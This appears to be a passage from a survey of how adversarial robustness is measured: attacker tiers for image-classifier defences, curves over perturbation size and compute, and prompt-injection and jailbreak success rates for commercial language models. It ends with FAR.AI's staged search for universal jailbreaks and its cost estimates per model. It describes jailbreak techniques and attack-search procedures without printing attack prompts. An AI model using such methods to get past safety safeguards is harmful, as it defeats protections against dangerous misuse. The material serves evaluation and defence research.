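The attackers in the contest couldn't query their targets. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) studied a stronger black-box attacker, who trains a surrogate on the defence's answers and then transfers attacks from it. The paper graded this attacker by how much of the defence's training data they have: 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. It left out attackers who rely on queries alone, because slight randomness in a defence can be enough to stop them.

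They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. For each defence $i$ they reported the gain over having no defence,

$$A_i = D_i - V,$$

where $D_i$ is the defence's accuracy on the adversarial images and $V$ is the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the same attack. If the undefended classifier labels 40% correctly and the defence 65%, the gain is 25 points. Mahmood and colleagues called any smaller gain marginal.

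At the 100% grade, seven of the nine defences made only marginal gains on CIFAR-10, and a different set of seven made only marginal gains on Fashion-MNIST. The next table gives the results across the grades for the attack that worked best on the undefended classifier. Averages are over all five grades.

| Defence | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer zones | 10.3 points at 1% for one version, larger at higher grades | At every grade; 80.9 points at 100% for another version |
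| The Odds are Odd | 19.3 points on average | 2.3 points on average |
| Barrage of random transforms | At least 12 points at 100%; mostly none or a loss at lower grades | From 25% upwards |
| Feature distillation | 13.8 points at 100%; none or a loss at lower grades | Generally a loss |
| ComDefend | About none | 8.8 points on average |
| Error-correcting codes | A loss, except at 1% | 6.8 points on average |
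| Ensemble diversity | A slight loss | About none |
| Distribution classifier | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| k-Winners-Take-All | About none or a slight loss | About none or a slight loss |

Later white-box attacks broke the k-Winners-Take-All defence almost completely. The k-Winners-Take-All paper had also claimed that the defence resisted transferred attacks better than ordinary networks, but had tested this only with a weak attack that didn't adapt to the defence. Against the graded attacker, it did no better than an ordinary network in almost all cases.

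Buffer zones is the one clear case of a claim that held. It combines several classifiers, each of which transforms the image in its own secret way, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Of the nine teams, only its designers had already tested their defence against an attacker with both queries and training data, though only with the full set of data. Mahmood and colleagues found gains at the lower grades too. However, the version with the largest gains lost 17 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 16 on Fashion-MNIST.

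The defence's gain was smaller against weaker attackers, probably because a poorly informed attacker makes a poor copy of the classifier and fools even an undefended one less often. High accuracy in a weak tier may therefore have little to do with the defence, so a table of results by tier should include the undefended system's accuracy in each tier. A gain in one tier also does not imply a gain in the tier below. On CIFAR-10, two defences helped against an attacker with all the training data but not against attackers with less.

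Some of these defences were never claimed to resist this attacker. Feature distillation, for example, was originally tested against an attacker who trains a surrogate but can't query the defence. Mahmood and colleagues also ran a test without queries, with similar results. Only buffer zones and The Odds are Odd gained at least 25 points on CIFAR-10, and only buffer zones did on Fashion-MNIST.

### Defences that monitor queries

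Some researchers turned to black-box defences because white-box ones kept failing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a defence that examines a series of queries together to detect someone in the process of making an adversarial example. The paper combined this with existing defences against transfer attacks and called the result "the first unified defense that might offer black-box robustness".

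Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found that black-box attackers can still defeat stateful defences by adapting to them. This is another failure within the tier, because monitoring is supposed to stop attackers who query the target.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of monitoring defences, which store recent queries and flag a new query that is too similar to an earlier one. Lowering the similarity needed to raise an alarm catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, such as somebody who uploads several photographs of the same scene. A detection rate in a tier table therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since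 a system that flagged every query would detect every attack.

### PubDef and a deliberately narrow tier

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that the white-box attacker is unrealistic and that defending against one reduces accuracy on ordinary images too much. They chose a much weaker attacker, who can download any public model for the same task and use it to run known transfer attacks. This attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, or query the target many times. Sitawarin and colleagues expect other measures, such as keeping the parameters secret and limiting and monitoring queries, to deal with stronger attackers.

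With $s$ public models and $a$ attack algorithms, this attacker has $s \times a$ attacks to choose from. Sitawarin and colleagues used 24 models and 11 algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks, and reported accuracy under the most successful one. As in the contest's worst-attack score, the same attack is used on every image.

They treated the problem as a game between attacker and defender. In a small version with four public models and one algorithm, the defender trained four classifiers, each against attacks from one of the public models, and picked one of the four at random for each image. If both sides played as well as possible, average accuracy was 73.0%. A single classifier trained on a random mixture of the four attacks did better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy against each.

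PubDef is a classifier of the second kind. Its designers trained it on attacks from only three or four public models to save computation. They chose models with different training methods, because the training method turned out to affect the defence most.

| Images | PubDef, unaltered | PubDef, strongest attack | Best adversarially trained model, unaltered | Best adversarially trained model, strongest attack |
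|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | about 62% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

Undefended classifiers misclassified every attacked image in all three sets, so weak attacks alone don't explain PubDef's accuracy. Most of the 24 public models were not used in its training, which suggests that it learned to resist more than the few that were. But the comparison was made in the tier PubDef was built for. Researchers mainly use adversarial training against white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters. PubDef's designers leave those attackers to other measures. They also don't claim that it resists attackers who train their own surrogate or make many queries, and they concede that it "is not appropriate in all scenarios".

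These results cover the public models and attacks of 2023. Developers keep publishing new models, and because the training method mattered so much, a model trained by a new method may be the most likely to produce attacks that PubDef can't resist. PubDef's tier also depends on another defense to stop attackers who query the target, and Feng and colleagues' results cast doubt on using monitoring for that. Sitawarin and colleagues have a stronger case for systems where one failed attempt exposes the attacker, and they give authentication and malware detection as examples.

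### Reading a tier table after a new attack

When a new attack produces a lower accuracy than the one in a tier table, the table's figure should change only if the attacker had nothing that the tier rules out. Uesato and colleagues found 0% accuracy for the denoiser, which belongs in the white-box row and leaves the no-box row unchanged. Dong and colleagues achieved an 82.6% success rate against the denoiser without access to it, so the no-box row has to change. Readers can't tell which row a new result belongs in unless the report lists what each attacker has.

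An entry that no attack has lowered deserves more trust if people have tried different kinds of attack. In the white-box tier, for example, Uesato and colleagues tested a classifier trained on strong adversarial images. Its accuracy was 47% against a gradient attack and 51% against a search that doesn't use gradients. For only 0.2% of images, the search succeeded where the gradient attack had failed. The researchers had expected this defence to hold, but they called the evidence far from conclusive. The published PubDef figures cover many attacks, but all 11 attack algorithms use gradients, and PubDef's designers selected them.

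If a tier no longer describes the people who might attack, another accuracy test in that tier won't help. The operator needs to check whether the tier's conditions still hold, such as whether the parameters are still secret and the query limit works. If the conditions have changed, the operator needs to use the table's row for a harsher tier. That row may be empty, as it would be for someone who had only the ensemble-trained model's first-round score.

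The difference between two rows also shows how much a secret protects against the attacks known at the time. For the denoiser, secrecy seemed to help a great deal in 2017 and much less by 2019. In a more recent example from language models, keeping the design of the MELON defence secret would, by Nasr and colleagues' figures, have stopped only a minority of the attacks that succeeded when the attacker had a full description of it.

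## Robustness as a curve over attacker effort

Attackers in the same tier can differ greatly in how much effort they are able or willing to make. A tier table gives each tier one figure, measured at whatever level of effort the testers chose. Testers can instead measure attack success at many levels and plot the results. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against classifiers, calls such a plot a security evaluation curve. It shows how well the classifier performs as the attack gets stronger.

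An attacker's strength can mean how far he may change the input, how many attempts he gets, or how much computation he uses. The size of the change isn't effort in the ordinary sense, because a larger change usually makes the attacker's search easier, though it also makes the input more conspicuous.

### Curves over the size of the change

To draw a curve for an image classifier, testers look for the smallest change that fools it on each photograph. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest such change they find for photograph $x_i$, robust accuracy at a limit of $\varepsilon$ is

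$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\right].$$

Suppose the smallest fooling changes for five photographs are 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps per colour value. Accuracy is then 60% at a limit of 4 steps, 40% at 8 steps and zero at 12. A conventional test at 8 steps would give only the 40% figure. Researchers call a search for the smallest change a minimum-norm attack. Like any measured robust accuracy, each point on the curve is an upper bound on the true value.

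In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank defences at one standard size of change. They started with seven search methods and divided a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among them. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to compute its output or backwards to compute a gradient. Their procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever method lowered the curves most per query. They chose the combinations (ensembles) on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each.

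They measured the size of a change in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any colour value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack for changes of the standard size.

| Norm | Queries AutoAttack used per image | Models on which the ensemble did at least as well | Average accuracy under the ensemble, compared with AutoAttack |
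|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 219 to 3,682 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 372 to 7,006 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 192 to 6,691 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack uses fewer queries on weak models because it stops working on an image once it has fooled the model. The largest ensembles always used more queries than AutoAttack, and under $\ell_\infty$, the norm that researchers test most, they were slightly weaker. They did best under $\ell_2$, where one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble. Even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under this norm, and AutoAttack used more than 5,800 queries on seven of them.

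Each run of AutoAttack also gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten perturbation sizes for each model to draw the whole curve. When they compared whole curves, the largest ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 13, 12 and 10 of the 13 models under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ respectively. But they scored each curve by its distance from the best results of their own pool of attacks, which favours ensembles drawn from that pool, so the comparison at the standard perturbation size is fairer.

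Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smaller budgets to screen new defences. Because more queries can only lower a curve, a developer can reject a candidate without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. In their example, this saved two thirds of the query budget. The shortcut assumes that the established defence's curve is close to its true robustness. But that curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the candidate's.

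### Adding computation to the threat model

A curve over the size of the change rates two attacks as equal if they find equally small changes, even if one takes far longer. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes computation in the attacker's budget. The paper splits known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the error score an attack is designed to increase and the rule for choosing its next step. Recombining these components produced 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored.

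Some of these attacks need the gradient of a single error score at each step, which takes one backward pass. Others need the model's full Jacobian, a table of how every input value affects the score of every label. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, that takes about 1,000 backward passes. Sheatsley and colleagues remark that researchers have largely overlooked how much computation the Jacobian requires.

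They compared every attack with a theoretical one, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget matches whichever real attack reduced accuracy the most. The area between an attack's curve and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's curve measures how far the attack falls short. Across seven datasets, the ranking of attacks depended heavily on the type of data, whether the model was adversarially trained, and how the budget was defined. A tester who draws a curve with only one attack may therefore estimate robustness reasonably well on one dataset and greatly overestimate it on another.

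### Compute to break a language model

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks. In their tests, an attack submits a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attack tries another prompt, up to a limit of $\lambda$ attempts. For each of the $N$ requests, let $C_i(\lambda)$ be the computation the attack spends on request $i$ before it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The empirical risk and the average cumulative computation are

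$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{requests broken within } \lambda \text{ attempts}}{N}, \qquad \bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{C_1(\lambda) + \dots + C_N(\lambda)}{N}.$$

Plotting $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ for each value of $\lambda$ gives the risk-compute curve. Computation is measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and a TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs, and an attack breaks one request on the first attempt, another on the second, a third on the fifth, and a fourth never. After two attempts, half the requests are broken, so the risk is 50%. The attack has used 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 20 on each of the others. The average of 17.5 TFLOPs per request is the compute to 50% risk, written $C_{@0.5}$. The compute per success is twice as high, because only half the requests were broken. If an attack never reaches 50% risk within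 the limit, $C_{@0.5}$ is infinite.

Ehghaghi and colleagues' other summary, average efficiency, is the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the largest value of $\bar{C}$. It can distinguish between two attacks even if neither reaches 50%. The printed formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they seem to have been divided by computation again.

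The experiment covered ten models from three families and three attacks:

- JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal.
- GCG is a white-box attack that uses gradients to alter a string of characters at the end of the request. It tries 128 candidate changes per step, so each step takes far more computation than an attempt with the other two.

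Ehghaghi and colleagues used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar test set, JailbreakBench. They allowed up to ten attempts and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. Their most instructive comparison is between Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, and a version with additional safety training called SafeRL. These are the HarmBench results, with average efficiency in thousandths of risk per TFLOP:

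| Attack | ASR after ten attempts, original → SafeRL | Compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, original → SafeRL | Average efficiency, original → SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 | 22.1 → 16.0 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 | 16.6 → 7.6 |
| GCG | 36% → 67% | never reached → 189.0 | 0.9 → 2.1 |

Reporting only the most successful attack would show that safety training lowered the ASR from 98% to 83%, but not that GCG succeeded almost twice as often afterward. Ehghaghi and colleagues think GCG's success rate rose because SafeRL's training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. They didn't test this explanation.

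The GCG row does not show that SafeRL is weaker against white-box attackers in general. A white-box attacker can also use PAIR and the ready-made disguises, and so succeeds on at least 98% of requests with the original model and at least 83% with SafeRL. Ten steps are also very few for GCG, which testers normally run for hundreds. It starts from a string of 20 exclamation marks and replaces one token (a word or part of a word) per step, so at least half the string is unchanged after ten steps. JailBroken can try most of its eight disguises in ten attempts. Ten attempts therefore test JailBroken much more fully than GCG, and GCG's 36% and 67% are poor estimates of what it could do with a full search.

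For an attacker who wants to break half of the requests with as little computation as possible, the JailBroken row matters most. SafeRL raised the computation this attacker needs by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, and by 21% on JailbreakBench. That is a much smaller improvement than the PAIR results alone suggest.

The compute axis adds the most information beyond the ASR when all the attacks succeed. Against Tulu3-Base, a model without safety training, all three attacks reached 100%, but GCG took 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk and JailBroken took 9.2. When success rates differ, the ASR usually gives the same ranking as the compute measures. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that later training stages made Tulu3 easier to break, and they acknowledge that the ASR follows the same trend. On JailbreakBench, they describe a notably higher compute barrier for one of two Tulu3 versions that GCG broke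 equally often, but the difference (494 against 483 TFLOPs) is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is more than 20.

Model size also explains some of the differences in computation. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, GCG's compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold, but most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, since the larger one has about 15 times as many parameters and needs about 15 times as much compute to run. The larger model did resist somewhat better, as GCG's ASR fell from 99% to 73%.

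Counting the judge's computation as part of the attacker's adds another distortion, because an attacker who reads the answers himself doesn't need a judge. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so with the smallest target, checking an answer takes far more computation than generating it. By the paper's formula and average text lengths, one check should take about 32 TFLOPs, yet the reported total for JailBroken to reach 50% risk on that target is 8.2 TFLOPs. The absolute figures are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models of the same size, such as the two versions of Qwen3-4B.

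### Success after repeated attempts

Outsiders often can't calculate computation for commercial models, whose size is secret, but they can count attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In two of them every attempt has a 50% chance of success, and in the other 98 no attempt can succeed. The average success rate on a first attempt is 1%, as before, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker succeeds in only 2% of them. Whenever attempts are independent within a scenario but scenarios differ in difficulty, using the average rate in the formula overstates the result. Learning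 has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can make his next attempt more likely to succeed than his first. Developers can also interrupt the series by blocking an account or fixing the weakness.

Anthropic publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its new Claude models. They include the success rate of prompt injections by number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column shows what the formula would predict from the result of one attempt.

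| Model | After one attempt | After more attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were run on the same test, so the other rows can't be used to compare models. In every row the measured rate is below the prediction, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is large. Among the cases that had survived ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded about 0.65% of the time on average, compared with 4.7% for the first attempt, because attacks had already succeeded on the easier cases. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore overstate how often persistent attackers succeed, though quoting that rate alone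 would greatly understate it.

The comparison between developers also changes when attackers get several attempts. In Anthropic's own comparison, on the test used for Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

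Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on a test with known attacks, and that Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Without figures for several numbers of attempts, a buyer can't tell whether a low score would stay low against a persistent attacker.

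The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

A rising curve can partly reflect the judge's mistakes, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 40% of requests within ten attempts. PAIR is particularly exposed to this because its prompts can drift away from the original request. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the original request was for a way to download files from The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, PAIR had rewritten this as a question about how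 to set up a program to download and share open-source software. The model gave an ordinary answer, and the judge counted it as a success because it is given the rewritten prompt and not the original goal.

### Crossing curves and summary scores

Curves make it easy to compare two systems when one does better at every budget, but often neither does. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 models on CIFAR-10 at different sizes of change under $\ell_2$, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some movement is expected, because the ranking at very small changes is almost the same as the ranking by ordinary accuracy. But some curves also cross beyond the standard size. At that size, a model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 71.1% accuracy and one trained against several norms kept 58.9%, but the second model did better at larger sizes.

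A buyer has to decide which budgets matter, and many people will want a single score instead. Scionis and colleagues offer one, the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under the curve of an ideal model, which matches the most robust real model on each image. On this index, the model trained against several norms scores 60.4% and the other scores 59.5%. A buyer who sees only these scores can't tell that the curves cross, or that the second model leads by twelve points at the standard size.

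The index avoids choosing one size of change, but it gives every size equal weight up to the point where the ideal model fails on every image. This weighting may not match the attackers a buyer expects. A model's score also depends on the other models in the comparison, because a new model that is unusually robust on some images raises the ideal curve and lowers every other model's score. Scionis and colleagues therefore fix and publish the set of reference models. They also advise developers to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their own use, which a single score doesn't show.

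The compute needed to reach 50% risk has a similar weakness. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B was more robust than SafeRL at low compute and less robust at high compute. Reaching 50% risk took 44.8 TFLOPs against SafeRL and 31.3 against the original, so a developer who looked only at those figures would miss SafeRL's disadvantage against attackers who give up early.

A curve also measures robustness only to the attacks used to produce it. The model that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 ranked in the bottom half under each of the other norms. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based white-box attacks, and they warn that their curves are unreliable for defences that obfuscate gradients. Such a defence could look robust along the whole curve because its obfuscated gradients made every attack fail.

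A curve that levels off can mislead in the same way. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG's strings on a small Qwen2.5 model and sent them to Qwen3-8B. Risk rose quickly and then stayed near 15%, and they concluded that this attack wouldn't reach 50% at any budget. But they tested only ten steps, and GCG's strings would have kept changing in a longer search. More steps, or a surrogate more like the target, might have changed where the curve levelled off.

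## What it costs an attacker to succeed

A count of operations or attempts leaves out much of what an attacker pays for, such as an expert's time or a new account after each ban. Security researchers combine all of this into the cost to break, the estimated expense of finding an attack that meets a stated success criterion. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) defined it for ordinary software as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. He borrowed the idea from cryptography, where people judge a cipher by the cost of breaking it with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods.

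A cost in money can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, as long as the thief can't spread the cost of one attack over ten or more thefts.

Schechter proposed measuring the cost with rewards. If a company offers $5,000 for a way into a rival's product and somebody sells it one, breaking the rival's product costs at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. To get a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that a break costs at least the reward. The lower bound is less reliable because it assumes that everyone able to find a vulnerability has heard of the offer and would rather take the reward than use the attack.

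Schechter defines the cost to break as the lowest cost to anyone, so one successful search gives an upper bound on it. A failed search provides little evidence about the cost to someone who would search differently.

### Paying for changes, failures and expertise

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of accounting to machine learning through three practical cases: Facebook's defences against abuse, a security company's detector for phishing pages, and a public contest in evading classifiers. Most of the pages that gave the phishing detector trouble used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. Anyone with an image editor can do that, whereas a gradient attack needs a specialist and usually a surrogate model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model should estimate what an attack costs the attacker,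 including human effort, and what a defence costs the defender. Cases like these include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they may undercount skilled attackers.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build prices into the attack itself. Tabular data are records with named fields, such as card payments or loan applications. Tests on images limit how visible a change may be, but a fraudster altering a payment record cares more about what each alteration costs. Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of turning record $x$ into $x'$, and $g(x')$ the attacker's gain if the classifier accepts $x'$. One of their attackers has a fixed budget $B$, and another wants a profit of at least $\tau$:

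$$c(x,x') \le B \qquad\text{or}\qquad g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau.$$

Suppose a fraudulent payment passes as genuine if the attacker uses a more trusted type of card, which costs $30. An attacker with a $30 budget can get either a $500 payment or a $20 payment past the classifier. An attacker who wants a profit will only attempt the $500 payment. Kireev and colleagues designed attacks and defences for both kinds of attacker and tested them on data about payment fraud, loan applications and Twitter bots. The results depend on the assumed costs, though. If the card really costs $5, the $20 payment is profitable too.

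Failed attempts also have a price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object to measuring query-based attacks by their total number of queries. A system that filters out malware or harmful images may throttle or suspend an account that keeps sending them, so a query that the system flags costs the attacker more than one it lets through. If an attack makes $Q$ queries, of which the system flags $F$, its cost is roughly

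$$c_{\text{query}}\,Q + c_{\text{flag}}\,F.$$

Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent, and each flagged query costs another 10 cents in replacement accounts. An attack with 10,000 queries, 4,000 of them flagged, costs $410. An attack with 50,000 queries, 1,000 of them flagged, costs only $150, although it rates as five times worse by the usual measure, the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing attacks of this kind make a large number of flagged queries. They redesigned several and cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though this often took many more queries in total.

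The cost of being flagged depends on how easily an attacker can replace a banned account. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks this cost is low at present. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says account resellers make bans cheap to get around and suggests that developers require a minimum deposit.

### FAR.AI's test of four language models

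*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, is the most direct attempt to estimate the cost of breaking commercial language models. It estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The team wrote 72 requests for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half of the requests ask for dangerous technical details without stating a motive, and half openly state a harmful aim.

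The attacks are built from 67 known techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 from techniques that usually work. None of the attacks adapts to the target's answers.

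Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally it faced all 72 requests and counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

The first stage loses few good attacks. One that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it.

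The main tests took place in two weeks in June and July 2026. An attack counts once in this table even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
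| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's choice of techniques made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The published prices are for random search only, so they don't reflect the expert's higher hit rate or pay.

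Results also differed by domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok 4.5. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten under expert guidance. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the results when it describes a $58 attack that extracts harmful information in every domain.

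Some attackers also don't need a universal jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did so once each, and Claude Fable 5 never did. For an attacker who wanted one of those 15 answers, the cost to break was only the cost of repeating the request.

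### How the evaluator's mistakes affect the count

Timm and colleagues used three automated scores to judge whether the model complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it supplied. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the combined verdict wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Misses on that scale could hide many universal jailbreaks. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for a judge's mistakes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75% with these error rates. In biology, where the evaluator missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% on average and usually fall short of 75%.

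That calculation is probably too harsh. For the two models that broke often, Timm and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the evaluator had passed and rejected. An effective jailbreak produces a smaller share of rejected answers, so the evaluator has fewer chances to miss a success. Of the 206 rejected answers from those two models, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the same share applies to a jailbreak that the evaluator passes on 75% of requests, the jailbreak truly works on about 80%. The ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 also show that an attack can meet the threshold in biology. Still, half of the 40 rejected biological answers in the sample were real successes, so the zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology are weaker evidence than the zeros elsewhere.

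The error rates may be a little low. Timm and colleagues had people recheck the 84 answers on which the evaluator and the human disagreed, which reduced the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They didn't recheck the answers on which both agreed, though both could have been wrong. The sample also came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it included neither of the models with no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard.

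### From attacks to dollars

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply a total of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each random attack on Grok cost about $3.65 to test, and 6.3% of the attacks worked.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop when he has it. He also has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who draws attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests on any that work at least half the time. He stops at the first one that passes the longer test. They chose 103 so that a statistical test could distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost for one model and domain is

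$$\text{cost} = c\,\big[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\big]\cdot\frac{N}{W}\cdot R.$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt at the developer's published rates, and $s$ is the average probability that an attack passes the short test. The attacker reuses the first 8 attempts in the longer test, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per attack. $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $W$ is the sum of their probabilities of passing both tests. $W$ is therefore roughly the number of working attacks, and $N/W$ is the number the attacker expects to try. When calculating $W$, Timm and colleagues mark down attacks that worked on less than 90% of requests and ignore those that worked on 50% or less.

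$R$ corrects for near-duplicate attacks. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques the attacks share by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to the whole pool. $R$ is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common, and 10 if ten equally reliable attacks are identical.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the short test, and a pool of 1,000 has $W = 20$ and $R = 2$. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack on average and expects to try 50 attacks, which costs $43.75. The correction for duplicates doubles this to $87.50.

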